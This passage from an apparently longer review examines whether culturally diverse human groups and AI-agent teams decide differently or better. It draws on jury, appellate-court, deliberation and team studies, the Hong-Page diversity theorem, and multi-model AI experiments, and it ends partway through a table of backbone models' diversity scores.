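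Researchers can find groups with similar values from people's choices as well as from surveys. *Learning the Value Systems of Societies from Preferences* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2025) uses the choices of 388 train travellers in Switzerland, who each chose between two routes nine times. The researchers assumed that three values guided these choices: saving time, saving money and comfort.

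The algorithm begins with several possible sets of weights on the three values. It assigns each traveller to the set that best predicts their choices, adjusts each set to fit the travellers assigned to it, and repeats both steps. It also favours sets that lead to clearly different choices, so that it does not describe the same group twice.

With only one set of weights for everyone, almost all the weight went to comfort, and the model matched 80.7% of the average traveller's choices. Three sets raised this to 84.5%:

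| Group | Average number of travellers | Largest weight | Share travelling on business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Comfort | 262 | 0.92 | 6% |
| Time | 88 | 0.70 | 23% |
| Cost | 38 | 0.89 | 3% |

The algorithm had no information on why anyone was travelling, so the high share of business travellers in the second group is some evidence that the groups are real. The single consensus gave almost no weight to time or money, so it left out what mattered most to about a third of the travellers.

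The evidence for exactly three groups is weaker. The algorithm always used as many groups as the researchers allowed, and two groups scored best on the researchers' own index. They chose three because two groups were hardly better than one at matching people's choices.

In a follow-up, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, Holgado-Sánchez, Vamplew and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to sequences of decisions and learn a course of action for each group as well as its weights. Both studies assume that people largely agree on what each value means and differ only in how much they care about it. That assumption is safe for the price of a train ticket but much less so for security or respect, which people from different cultures may rank equally highly but understand in opposite ways.

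## Do culturally diverse groups of people decide differently?

Mixed groups often reach different decisions from uniform ones. In some of the best studies, this is partly because members vote differently when the group is mixed. But most of the evidence comes from American juries and courts, where members differ in race, sex or political party. The large studies of values across countries mostly record individuals' views, which are weak evidence of how those people would decide together.

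### Telling the two causes apart

One test compares the group's decision with the outcome that members' private votes, cast before they met, would have produced. Any difference between the two cannot be a composition effect, because the members are the same people.

The test must include uniform groups as well as mixed ones, because discussion can change votes in both. Suppose 60% of the members of uniform groups privately support a camera network, and discussion lowers this to 50%. In mixed groups, support starts at 40% and falls to 20%. The final gap between uniform and mixed groups is 30 points. The 20 points that existed before discussion are the composition effect. The other 10 are an interaction effect, because discussion lowered support by 10 points in the uniform groups and by 20 in the mixed ones.

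The timing of the private vote matters because members who have already seen who else is in the group may have adjusted their votes before filling in the form. The test would then count this adjustment as composition.

A researcher also has to know how votes turn into a decision. This is simple under majority rule, but a jury that must be unanimous can start out split four to two and end with either verdict or no verdict. In 1973, the psychologist James Davis proposed describing such groups with a "social decision scheme", which gives the probability of each outcome for each starting split. The initial majority usually wins, and larger majorities win more often.

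When people are assigned to groups at random, researchers who lack private votes can instead compare how similar people vote in groups with different members.

| What a study compares | What it can show |
| --- | --- |
| Decisions of mixed and uniform groups | The total difference, with both causes combined |
| Opinions before and after discussion, in uniform groups only | The effect of discussion, but not of diversity |
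| Private votes and decisions, in mixed and uniform groups | Both causes, if members vote before they know who is in the group |
| Votes of similar people placed in different groups by chance | The interaction effect on those people |

### Mock juries in Michigan

Sommers (2006), in *On Racial Diversity and Group Decision Making*, assembled 29 mock juries of six people, most of them recruited while on real jury duty. Fifteen juries had four White members and two Black members, and the rest were all White. All the juries watched a 30-minute video summary of the trial of a Black man charged with sexual assault. Each juror voted privately before the discussion began.

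| Jurors | Private votes for "guilty" |
| --- | --- |
| White jurors in all-White juries | 50.5% |
| White jurors in mixed juries | 33.8% |
| Black jurors in mixed juries | 23.3% |

The White jurors in the two kinds of jury had seen the same trial, but they had been sitting around a table with the rest of their jury since the start. The gap between the first two rows is therefore an interaction effect that occurred before anyone discussed the case.

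These figures imply an average of 30% guilty votes in a jury of four White and two Black members, about 20 points below the all-White juries. If the White members had voted as White jurors did in all-White juries, the average would have been 41%. The Black jurors' own votes therefore account for about 9 of the 20 points, and the change in the White jurors' votes accounts for about 11. This split is imprecise because the sample is small, and the true shift among White jurors could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 31 points. There were also no all-Black juries, so the Black jurors' votes may have been influenced by serving with White jurors.

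The verdicts differed much less than the private votes:

| Verdict after up to an hour | Mixed juries | All-White juries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Not guilty | 8 | 9 |
| Guilty | 0 | 1 |
| No agreement | 7 | 4 |

Half the jurors in the all-White juries had privately voted guilty, yet only one of those juries convicted and nine acquitted. Discussion seems to have moved them towards acquittal even without diversity. The experiment is good evidence that mixing a jury changes private votes, but it provides hardly any evidence that mixing changes verdicts, because there were too few convictions for Sommers to compare verdicts statistically.

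The mixed juries were more racially diverse than the all-White ones but also less divided in opinion, since a group that splits 30 to 70 disagrees less than one that splits 50 to 50.

Discussions in the mixed juries lasted longer than in the all-White ones (51 minutes on average, compared with 38) and covered more of the facts of the case, with fewer errors. Black jurors' contributions do not mainly explain this, since White jurors raised more new facts each in mixed juries (5.3 on average) than in all-White ones (4.3), and Black jurors raised 4.7. Racism came up in five of the all-White juries, and each time somebody objected that it was not a proper subject. Somebody objected in only two of the nine mixed juries where it came up.

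Sommers suspects that sitting with Black jurors reminded White jurors to guard against prejudice, but acknowledges that they may have wanted the others' approval. In the same experiment, a questionnaire that asked about racism had roughly the same effect as sitting with Black jurors, which fits the first explanation. Half the juries answered it before the trial, and 34% of their members then voted guilty, compared with 47% of those who had answered neutral questions.

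This makes the result hard to apply to culture in general. White Americans who judge a Black defendant know that others may suspect them of bias, but Brazilians and Kenyans choosing between a heritage festival and safety cameras may feel no such pressure. Even if they did, it might not push them towards each other's values.

### Real juries in Florida

Mock jurors' verdicts have no legal consequences. The best-known study of real juries, by the economists Shamena Anwar, Patrick Bayer and Randi Hjalmarsson (2012), covers more than 700 felony trials in two Florida counties. It compares conviction rates by the make-up of the jury pool, the group of people called in for the day, from whom the court selects a jury. Chance largely determines who is called on a given day.

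| Jury pool | Black defendants convicted | White defendants convicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Black members | 81% | 66% |
| At least one Black member | 71% | 73% |

The outcome clearly changed, and White defendants did worse with a mixed pool, so the change was not simply towards leniency. But nobody recorded how jurors would have voted before deliberating, so the study measures only the total difference. A Black member of the pool may have joined the jury and voted differently, influenced the other jurors, or led the lawyers to object to different people.

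An earlier version, *Jury Discrimination in Criminal Trials* (Bayer, Hjalmarsson and Anwar, 2010), reproduces the patterns with a simple model of how courts select juries and how juries decide. In its simulations, jurors of the same race differ in how much evidence they need to convict, and defendants of both races would do better with jurors of their own race. This is compatible with a pure composition effect, but it does not rule out influence in the jury room, because a model without influence can fit data that influence helped to produce.

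### Judges with randomly assigned colleagues

US federal courts of appeals decide most cases by majority vote in panels of three judges. Courts assign judges to panels more or less at random, so researchers can see how similar judges vote when they sit with different colleagues.

*Ideological Voting on Federal Courts of Appeals* (Sunstein, Ellman and Schkade, 2004) studied rulings on contested subjects such as affirmative action, sex discrimination and environmental rules. It used the appointing president's party as a rough measure of each judge's politics. Democratic appointees cast liberal votes 51% of the time and Republican appointees 38%. The last column below shows how often each panel would reach a liberal decision if its judges voted independently at those rates.

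| Appointed by | Liberal rulings | Expected from independent votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Three by Democrats | 61% | 51% |
| Two by Democrats, one by a Republican | 50% | 45% |
| One by a Democrat, two by Republicans | 39% | 38% |
| Three by Republicans | 34% | 32% |

The two kinds of uniform panel differ by 27 points, whereas independent votes would produce a difference of 19. This comparison is rough because three judges hearing the same case would often agree without influencing each other, and because the 51% and 38% already include any influence from colleagues.

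The individual votes are more direct evidence. Across all these cases, the appointing party of a judge's two colleagues predicted the judge's vote at least as well as the judge's own appointing party did. In several areas of law, a Democratic appointee who sat with two Republican appointees was as likely to vote conservatively as a Republican appointee who sat with two Democratic appointees.

There were exceptions. Party made no difference in criminal appeals, federalism cases or disputes over the taking of private property. On abortion and the death penalty, Democratic and Republican appointees voted differently, but their colleagues did not affect their votes. These two subjects are probably the closest in the study to a clash of cultural values. If the same holds outside courts, a mixed group may show a composition effect but no interaction effect on the questions people care about most.

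Votes on a panel are public, so a judge may vote with the others without being persuaded, and Sunstein and colleagues could not tell persuasion from conformity. A lone judge may decide that a dissent isn't worth the trouble, or may trade a vote for a more moderate written opinion. A lone judge can also threaten to expose colleagues who ignore the law, which would give that judge influence even though the majority has enough votes to decide the case.

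### Does a woman or a Black judge change the others' votes?

*Untangling the Causal Effects of Sex on Judging* (Boyd, Epstein and Martin, 2010) compared votes by male judges on panels that included a woman with votes by similar men on all-male panels, across 13 areas of law. The votes were matched on politics, year, the lower court's decision and other traits. In sex discrimination cases, men were 12 to 14 percentage points more likely to side with the plaintiff when a woman sat with them. Female judges were about 10 points more likely than comparable men to side with the plaintiff.

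In the other 12 areas, including abortion, affirmative action and sexual harassment, they found no reliable effect of either kind. The one positive result is about four standard errors from zero, which chance would rarely produce even in 13 attempts. Boyd and colleagues conclude that female judges bring information about discrimination at work that male judges lack. If women just had different values, we would expect differences in more areas.

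In *Appellate court assignments as a natural experiment*, Erikson (2022) applied a stricter test to the same data, comparing judges only with others from the same court and period, and found an effect of similar size.

Race seems to have a larger effect. Kastellec (2013), in *Racial Diversity and Judicial Influence on Appellate Courts*, examined 182 cases on affirmative action (programmes that favour members of disadvantaged groups). Black judges voted for the disputed programme 94% of the time. Other judges did so 53% of the time when they had no Black colleague and 81% when they had one.

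If the other judges had kept voting for the programme 53% of the time, independently of each other and regardless of who sat with them, replacing one of three non-Black judges with a Black judge would have raised the share of panels that upheld it from 54% to 75%. The increase would have been smaller if the remaining two tended to agree. The actual share rose from 53% to 90%. So the Black judge's own vote can account for perhaps half of the change, and the rest came from colleagues who voted differently.

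Only 30 of the cases had a Black judge on the panel, and about 90% of the votes by Black judges in the data came from Democratic appointees. Party does not seem to be the whole explanation, though. Non-Black Republican appointees upheld 36% of the programmes when they sat with two other Republican appointees, and about the same share when a non-Black Democratic appointee replaced one of those two. When the Democratic appointee was Black, the non-Black Republican appointees upheld 86%, though that figure must be based on few votes.

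Other studies disagree about where such effects occur. An unpublished paper by Charles Cameron and Craig Cummings, cited by Kastellec, found only a limited effect of race in affirmative action cases. In *Broadening Diversity on the Bench*, Hu (2018) found that having a woman or a Black judge on the panel made liberal rulings more likely across all cases, but not in cases specifically about gender or race, which is nearly the reverse of the pattern in the other studies. Burbank and Farhang studied class actions and found that panels were more likely to let a group of plaintiffs sue together if they had one Black judge or two women, but not if they had only one woman.

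The evidence is therefore fairly strong that some judges vote differently depending on who sits with them, but much weaker on when they do. The judges in all these studies also share a profession, a legal system and a habit of agreeing in public. None of the studies measured the judges' values, and a woman and a man who went to the same law school may have closer values than two men from different countries.

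### When like-minded people talk

Uniform groups also change their members' opinions. *What Happened on Deliberation Day?* (Schkade, Sunstein and Hastie, 2007) studied 63 people from two Colorado cities, mostly liberal Boulder and mostly conservative Colorado Springs, in the summer of 2005. The participants met in ten groups, mostly of six according to Sunstein (2007), to discuss global warming, affirmative action and civil unions for same-sex couples. Everyone in a group came from the same city.

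The liberals became more liberal on all three subjects and the conservatives more conservative. The working-paper version by Sunstein, Schkade and Hastie reports that opinions within each group grew more alike and the gap between the two places widened. *When Deliberation Produces Extremism* (2010), a later paper on the experiment, reports that members' anonymous statements of opinion shifted too, so they were not just performing for each other.

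The experiment recorded opinions before and after discussion, so it can show that discussion changed minds, but without mixed groups it cannot show the effect of diversity. It suggests that how much a group's composition affects its decision depends on what happens before the vote. If two communities each discuss a proposal among themselves before voting, replacing members of one with members of the other will change the result more than it would have before the discussions.

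Discussion in mixed groups can reduce polarization. In September 2019, 523 Americans met in Dallas for an event called America in One Room. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how they read balanced briefing papers, talked in small moderated groups, questioned competing experts, and answered the same kind of survey before and after. James Fishkin, the political scientist behind the event, and several colleagues later reported that participants' policy views had become much less polarized, while those of a control group that stayed at home had not changed in the same way.

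Besides mixing people, the Dallas event provided moderators, experts and vetted briefings, any of which might have brought them together. Comparing the two events therefore doesn't show that mixing was the cause. A fair comparison would give the same materials and moderators to groups from one side only.

In both cases the participants were Americans grouped by their politics. Liberals and conservatives have different priorities, so political differences are closer to differences in values than sex or race are. But they also share a language and institutions, and have heard each other's arguments for years, which may not be true of people from distant cultures.

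### What the Moral Machine can and cannot show

The largest collection of moral choices from different countries comes from the Moral Machine, a website that asked visitors whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. In 2018, Edmond Awad and colleagues published results from about 40 million decisions by people in 233 countries and territories. They sorted 130 of the countries into three clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern.

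People everywhere tended to spare humans over animals, larger groups over smaller ones, and the young over the old, though the strength of these preferences varied between clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in the Eastern cluster, which includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. The preference for humans over pets was weaker in the Southern cluster, which includes much of Latin America.

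Differences of this kind can change the size of a majority without changing the winner of a vote. Suppose 75% of people in one country and 60% in another would spare a child over an elderly man. A group drawn from both countries will usually vote to spare the child, whatever the mix, although the minority is larger when more members come from the second country. The winner can change only if the countries are on opposite sides of 50%, or if the choice sets two preferences against each other, such as sparing the young and sparing more people when the choice is between one child and three elderly men.

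All of these are composition effects, and the data can't show any other kind because each visitor answered alone. The visitors also weren't representative of their countries. They had internet access and an interest in self-driving cars, and young men were overrepresented.

Some cross-national experiments test whether people behave differently depending on whom they deal with. In 2021, Angelo Romano and colleagues published one in which more than 18,000 people in 42 countries played a game where each of two players can give something up to benefit the other. Participants were more generous to partners from their own country than to foreigners, and the difference was similar across countries. Whether decisions were public or private had little effect.

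This is an interaction effect, and here nationality itself varies. But the players made individual choices about money, with no vote and no discussion. To find out whether a group from five countries would fund different projects than a single-country group, a researcher would have to randomly assign similar people to both kinds of group and collect their ballots before and after they met. The American jury and court studies come closer to that design than any of the work on national values does.

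### Ethnic division and public goods

Cities and countries make collective decisions on a larger scale. In *Public Goods and Ethnic Divisions* (1999), the economists Alberto Alesina, Reza Baqir and William Easterly found that more ethnically divided American cities spent a smaller share of their budgets on schools, roads, sewers and rubbish collection. Their measure of division is the probability that two residents picked at random belong to different groups:

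division = 1 − (sum of each group's squared share of the population)

A city split 60 to 40 scores 1 − (0.36 + 0.16) = 0.48. Ten equal groups would score 0.90.

This pattern has two natural explanations. Groups may want different things, so that no single project attracts much support, which is a composition effect. Or people may want the same things but be less willing to pay for them when members of other groups will benefit, which is an interaction effect. City budgets are not enough to tell these effects apart, and because people are not randomly assigned to cities, richer or poorer cities may also differ in ways that the statistical controls miss. The pattern itself is also disputed. In 2014, the political scientist Rachel Gisselquist reexamined the same study and concluded that its full results do not support a general negative effect of division.

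In a 2007 paper, James Habyarimana and colleagues tried to separate the explanations using experimental games with 300 residents of a poor neighbourhood in Kampala, Uganda. They found no evidence that members of the same ethnic group shared tastes in public goods, or that people cared more about the welfare of their own group. But people cooperated with members of their own group in situations where they did not cooperate with others, apparently because they expected cooperation in return and could punish those who failed to give it.

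If Kampala is typical, ethnic division affects public goods mostly through how people interact rather than what they want. Private ballots on which projects to fund would show little difference between the groups, so an analyst who relied on them would wrongly predict that a mixed neighbourhood would do as well as a uniform one at getting a drain built and maintained. However, one neighbourhood is weak evidence for a general rule, and groups that differ in religion or language may well want different schools.

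### Does ethnicity measure values?

All of this evidence bears less directly on cultural values because ethnicity is not a good measure of them. In *Culture, Ethnicity, and Diversity* (2017), Klaus Desmet, Ignacio Ortuño-Ortín and Romain Wacziarg tested how closely the two are related, using survey answers on norms, values and attitudes from 76 countries. A person's ethnic group predicted their answers to some extent, but most of the variation lay within ethnic groups. Countries with more ethnic groups were no more diverse in their values than other countries.

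A country can be divided both by ethnicity and by values without the two divisions being related. This would be the case if half of each of two ethnic groups favoured tradition and half favoured openness to change. Replacing members of one group with members of the other would then leave the average vote unchanged. If instead everyone in the first group favoured tradition and everyone in the second favoured openness, the country would be just as diverse in ethnicity and in values, but the same replacement could change every result.

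The researchers found that civil conflict was more common, and public goods were worse, in countries where ethnicity and values overlapped more closely. This is a correlation between countries, and conflict could itself push ethnic groups' values apart. But it is a good reason for experimenters to measure members' values directly instead of inferring them from nationality or census category, because a group that looks mixed may be no more divided on a vote than one that looks uniform.

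## Are the decisions of diverse groups better?

In studies of human teams, diversity makes very little difference to performance on average. In theory, it can help a great deal on questions with a right answer, if members make different mistakes and the group can recognise a good answer when one of them has it. When members disagree about what they want, the possible standards for a good decision can conflict.

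### Majority votes on questions of fact

Suppose a committee must decide which of two heating schemes would prevent more deaths from cold. Each member has a 60% chance of being right, independently of the others. With three members, the chance that all are right is 0.6³, or 21.6%, and the chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. A majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time. This rises to 68% with five members and about 98% with 101.

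Under Condorcet's jury theorem (1785), if members err independently and each has the same better-than-even chance of being right, a majority of an odd-sized group is more reliable than any one member, and its reliability approaches certainty as the group grows. The opposite happens when members are more likely to be wrong than right. If each is right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and a majority of a very large group is almost certainly wrong.

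Independence is a demanding condition. Suppose that half the time, all members rely on the same newspaper report, which is right 60% of the time, and otherwise they judge independently. A group of 101 is then right only about 79% of the time, and no group of any size can exceed 80%. The political scientist Krishna Ladha showed in 1992 that correlated votes of this kind weaken the theorem.

People from different cultures may rely on different sources and so make different mistakes, which is the best theoretical reason to expect a mixed group to do well. But different mistakes help only if the members are fairly good judges. Here is how often a majority of three would be right on a long list of yes-or-no questions:

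| Each member is right on | All three err on the same questions | Their errors overlap as little as possible |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two-thirds of the questions | 67% | 100% |
| One-third of the questions | 33% | 0% |

In the top right cell, each member is wrong about a different third of the questions, so the other two always outvote whoever is wrong. In the bottom right cell, each member is right about only a different third, so the other two always outvote whoever is right.

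### Averaging guesses

If the answer is a number, a group can average its members' guesses. Suppose three people guess that a scheme will prevent 40, 48 and 65 deaths, and the true number is 50. Their average is 51. The social scientist Scott Page explains the success of such averages with an identity:

group error = average individual error − diversity

The group's squared error is (51 − 50)², or 1. The members' squared errors are 100, 4 and 225, which average 109.67. Diversity is the average squared distance between the guesses and the group's answer, which is the average of 121, 9 and 196, or 108.67. So the identity gives 1 = 109.67 − 108.67.

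To see why it always holds, call a guess s, the group's average c and the truth t. Then s − t = (s − c) + (c − t), and squaring this gives

(s − t)² = (s − c)² + (c − t)² + 2(s − c)(c − t)

The last term disappears when we average over the members, because guesses above the group's average cancel out those below it. The average individual error therefore equals the diversity plus the group's error.

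Page's identity guarantees that the group's squared error is never larger than the average member's. Adding diversity does not necessarily reduce the group's error, because changing one guess usually changes both the average individual error and the diversity. If the third person guesses 80 instead of 65, diversity rises from 108.67 to 298.67, but the average individual error rises more, from 109.67 to 334.67, so the group's error increases from 1 to 36.

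*Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (Romaniega, 2023) quotes a lecture in which Page made this mistake, saying that a crowd can be badly wrong only if its diversity is small. Romaniega acknowledges that Page has put the point correctly elsewhere.

A new member helps by erring in the opposite direction from the others. Suppose the true value is 50 and three people guess 60, 62 and 64, so their average is 12 too high. If someone who guesses 28 replaces the third person, the average becomes 50, even though the newcomer is further from the truth than anyone else. An outsider could similarly offset the error of a group whose shared culture makes everyone too optimistic, but the spread of the guesses doesn't show whether this has happened.

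### Does diversity trump ability?

The best-known argument for diverse groups is about searching for a solution rather than voting on one. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine a solver who improves a proposal until they get stuck. Another solver then continues from that point, and the group stops when nobody can improve the proposal further.

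A small example from Romaniega shows how this works. There are four possible solutions, worth 0.25, 0.50, 0.75 and 1, and the table shows where each solver ends up from each starting point:

| Start | Solver 1 | Solver 2 | Solver 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 0.75 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average result | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

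Solver 1 is the best individual, but a hundred copies of solver 1 would still get stuck at 0.50. Solvers 1 and 2 together always reach the best solution. Solvers 2 and 3 together never stop below 0.75 and average 0.81, which is better than solver 1's average. Romaniega's claim that no group without solver 1 could outperform solver 1 here is therefore wrong if we go by average results.

Hong and Page's theorem makes four main assumptions:

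| Assumption | What it requires |
| --- | --- |
| Ability | No solver ever makes a solution worse |
| Difficulty | No solver finds the best solution from every starting point |
| Diversity | For any solution except the best, some solver can improve it |
| Uniqueness | One solver has the highest average result |

Under these conditions, with probability 1, there are group sizes at which a randomly drawn group outperforms a group of the same size made up of the best performers from a larger draw. As the larger draw grows, its best performers become more alike, and in the theorem they end up identical.

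According to the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), this is false as stated and trivial once corrected. It is false because two solutions might be equally good, so solvers can swap one for the other forever without making progress. It is trivial if no two solutions have the same value, because the diversity assumption then guarantees that all the solvers together find the best one, and the difficulty assumption guarantees that the best solver alone sometimes doesn't.

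Thompson also objects that the theorem depends on having many copies of the same solver. If there are six kinds of solver, a group picked by rolling a die 50 times would almost certainly include all six. If you rolled the die 10,000 times and kept the 50 best performers, they would almost certainly be copies of the same solver. An employer choosing among real applicants does not face a choice between two such groups.

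This criticism of the theorem seems right, but Hong and Page also ran a simulation that doesn't need clones. They arranged 2,000 solutions in a circle and gave each a random value between 0 and 100. A solver's method was a list of three step lengths from 1 to 12. A solver with the list (1, 4, 11) would look one place ahead, move there if that solution was better, then look four places ahead, and so on. Working together, ten random solvers averaged 94.53 and the ten best averaged 92.56. With groups of 20 the gap was smaller (94.72 against 93.78), partly because the larger group of top performers was more varied.

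Thompson replies that this shows the benefits of randomness, which computer scientists already knew about. The groups Thompson made as diverse as possible did worse than the median random group. In *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), Singer defends the original interpretation and argues that the dispute shows a need for clearer measures of diversity. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* (2017) calls Thompson's criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but finds the point about randomness valuable.

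In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019), Grim, Singer and colleagues repeated the simulation, and the random group won in 97.6% of 1,000 runs. They also found a more serious limitation, which is that the "best" solvers are just lucky. The values around the circle are random, so a method that does well on one problem is no more likely than any other to do well on the next. On one problem, all nine top methods included steps of 4 and 12, but on the next two problems, none of the top methods included either. When Grim and colleagues gave neighbouring solutions similar values, ability carried over from one problem to another, and groups of experts usually beat more diverse groups.

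Real problems usually have structure that an expert can learn, so the original simulation is weak evidence about whom to put on a committee. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* similarly concludes that diversity may sometimes matter more than ability, but that these models do not reliably show whether or when it does.

A simpler model by Geller and Misiurewicz (2023), in *Ability and Diversity of Skills*, avoids clones. Suppose that only one of 20 skills, picked at random, will solve a problem. Two people each have two skills, and a person with the right skill succeeds half the time. The pair solves the problem 7.5% of the time if they have the same two skills, and 10% of the time if their skills are all different. Greater ability also helps. In one of the model's examples, ability matters more for easy problems and diversity for hard ones. But *When Does Diversity Trump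 Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* cites research in which ability mattered more on difficult technical problems, and diversity mattered more when people estimated quantities.

### Different methods, same goal

All the solvers in Hong and Page's model agree on how good each solution is. The model describes people who think differently but want the same thing, such as engineers looking for the most efficient engine. It doesn't show whether a group should prefer a heritage festival to safety cameras.

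Differences in values can even remove the benefit. In the example with four solutions, suppose solver 2 dislikes the third solution and so refuses to move to it from the second. Solvers 1 and 2 then get stuck at 0.50, as solver 1 does alone, and their average falls from 1 to 0.75.

People from different cultures may well approach problems differently, which could help a mixed group if its members shared a goal. But Hong and Page themselves warn that groups with diverse identities often have more conflict, more trouble communicating, and less trust. Finding out whether the benefits outweigh these drawbacks requires experiments and surveys of real teams.

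### Evidence from human teams

In 2010, Günter Stahl and colleagues combined 108 studies of 10,632 teams. The culturally diverse teams were somewhat more creative, with a correlation of about 0.16, and their members were more satisfied. But these teams had more conflict about their tasks and were less cohesive. The correlation between cultural diversity and overall performance was close to zero.

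A follow-up by Jie Wang and colleagues (2019) looked only at creativity and innovation. Teams with diverse values and beliefs did better, while diversity in visible characteristics such as nationality or ethnicity made no overall difference. This fits the earlier evidence that ethnicity is a poor measure of values.

The largest review, by Lukas Wallrich and colleagues (2024), covers 615 reports and more than 2,600 results. Diversity in demographic background, job-related experience and thinking each correlated positively with performance, but each correlation was below 0.1. Even a correlation of 0.1 would give a team from the more diverse half of a sample only about a 53% chance of being in the better-performing half. The correlations were somewhat more positive on complex or creative tasks, and in countries with less collectivist and less hierarchical cultures.

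Most of these results compare teams that already existed, so diverse teams may have differed from the others in budget, management or the difficulty of their work. Diversity could also help some teams and harm others by similar amounts, which would produce an average near zero.

One reason for the small benefit may be that groups are bad at using what their members know. Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, asked 281 groups of five to choose one of three fictional cities to host a sporting event. Each member received only some of the facts. If we count each advantage as +1 and each drawback as −1, the cities score as follows:

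| | Eldoron | Myloria | Cragnio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All the facts | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| One member's facts | 1 or 2 | 3 | 1 or 2 |

Everyone therefore started with a reason to prefer Myloria, and only a group that pooled its facts could see that Eldoron was better. After ten minutes of online discussion, between 21% and 31% of groups chose Eldoron, depending on what help they had. That is no better than picking a city at random, though probably better than if they had voted without discussion.

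Some groups never mentioned the facts they needed, but that was only part of the problem. If the groups had added up the advantages and drawbacks they did mention, between 47% and 63% of them would have chosen Eldoron. An AI facilitator that encouraged quiet members to speak led groups to mention about three more of the 30 possible facts, but did not improve their decisions.

The participants all lived in the United States, and Alsobay and colleagues did not vary how diverse the groups were. Still, the experiment shows that a group can have all the knowledge it needs and use it poorly. In the mock jury study by Sommers, mixed juries discussed more facts with fewer errors, so a diverse group might be better at bringing facts into the discussion, but it would still have to give the new facts enough weight.

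### AI teams and the problem of choosing an answer

Teams of AI models make it easier to study separately how groups produce good ideas and how they choose between them. In *When Agents Disagree*, Maryanskyy, Budnikov and Kaliyev (2026) gave 42 tasks to a team of three different models (Claude Opus, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro) and to a team of three copies of Claude Opus. The tasks ranged from coding and mathematics to fiction and ethics, so many had no single right answer. AI judges compared each team's final answer with one that Claude Opus wrote alone. A win rate of 50% means the team did no better than the single model.

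| Team | How it arrived at a final answer | Win rate, original judges | Win rate, independent judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Three different models | A panel of other models picked the best | 81% | 61% |
| Three copies of one model | A panel of other models picked the best | 51% | 50% |
| Three different models | The team members voted | 50% | 51% |
| Three different models | Another model merged the three answers | 18% | 31% |

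The panel that picked answers in the first two rows also supplied the original judges, which inflated the diverse team's score. With independent judges, the advantage was much smaller but remained. Diversity made no difference when the team voted, and the merged answers were worse than a single model's.

Maryanskyy and colleagues explain this with a simple model. Suppose the diverse team's answers have an average quality of 6, its best answer has an average quality of 9, and the single model's answers have a quality of 7. Picking at random from the team's answers gives an average of 6, which is worse than using the single model. Diversity helps only if the selection method captures more than a third of the gap between 6 and 9, and it hurts if the method captures less.

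In an exploratory comparison, replacing GPT-5.4 with a weaker model, Claude Haiku, raised the win rate to 93% with the original judges and 73% with the independent ones. If only the members' average ability mattered, the win rate should have fallen.

The judges disagreed widely about how well the diverse team did with the panel's help. One of the three original judges gave it a win rate of 96% and another gave it 60%, and their agreement on individual comparisons was barely better than chance. If the answers differ in style and emphasis, which one is best depends partly on what the judge values. A culturally mixed group that appoints a judge to pick its best proposal has the same problem.

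### What does "better" mean when members want different things?

A committee can be good at solving problems without representing the people it decides for. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* argues that different concepts of diversity often come with different reasons for valuing it, so an argument for one may not support another. When members disagree about ends, we can still judge their decision by whether it serves a wide range of interests, whether the procedure was fair, and whether the losers can accept the result, though these standards can conflict.

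In the earlier town of ten residents, six want only A projects and four want only B projects. A committee of five will choose five projects of equal cost on the residents' behalf.

| Committee | Rule | Projects funded | Members who get something they want | Residents who get something they want |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five A | Majority | Five A | 5 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
| Three A, two B | Majority | Five A | 3 of 5 | 6 of 10 |
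| Three A, two B | Equal Shares | Three A, two B | 5 of 5 | 10 of 10 |

Under majority rule, if members vote as they would have alone, adding two B members to the committee doesn't help the B residents and makes the committee less satisfied with its decision. A researcher who asked only committee members would conclude that the uniform committee had done better, even though the town got the same projects from both. Researchers have to ask everyone a decision affects to judge how widely it serves people's interests.

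The second committee's procedure still seems fairer than the first's, because the B residents had representatives who could argue and vote. Being heard can also make a loss easier to accept. In a 1990 experiment by the psychologists Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley, an experimenter set students a work goal. Compared with students who had no say, those who could give their opinion first thought the process fairer, and those who could speak only after the decision thought it somewhat fairer.

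That last result makes acceptance a risky standard to use alone. A majority could keep a minority content by listening politely without changing the decision. Acceptance is also hard to compare across cultures. Joel Brockner and colleagues found in 2001 that people from cultures more comfortable with hierarchy reacted less negatively when they had no say. A group from such a culture might accept a decision that served it badly, while another group might protest one that gave it most of what it wanted.

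Many decisions depend on both facts and values. Before a vote on safety cameras, a diverse committee could average its members' estimates of how many crimes the cameras would prevent, and later check that estimate against what happened. Members could then vote on whether preventing those crimes is worth being watched. Diversity might improve the estimate if members' errors differ, but no similar test could show whether it improves the vote. However, Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem implies that a group that combines beliefs and values separately can choose something every member opposes.

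## Do AI agents with different cultural values decide differently?

AI agents that represent very different countries spread their votes over more options than agents that represent similar countries. The main experiment on this does not establish that such diversity changes which option wins. In the same experiment, agents running on the same language model disagreed much less than national surveys suggest they should.

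### How far apart are the agents?

Xu and colleagues tested how much cultural disagreement 18 language models produce. Each agent received the short instruction naming its country and then answered 223 questions from the World Values Survey. In the main test, five agents with the same backbone model (the language model an agent runs on) represented Brazil, China, Mexico, Nigeria and New Zealand. Their diversity score is the average distance between two agents' answers, from 0 to 100. Here are six of the models:

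| Backbone model | Released | Diversity |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 36.12 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | July 2024 | 34.98 |
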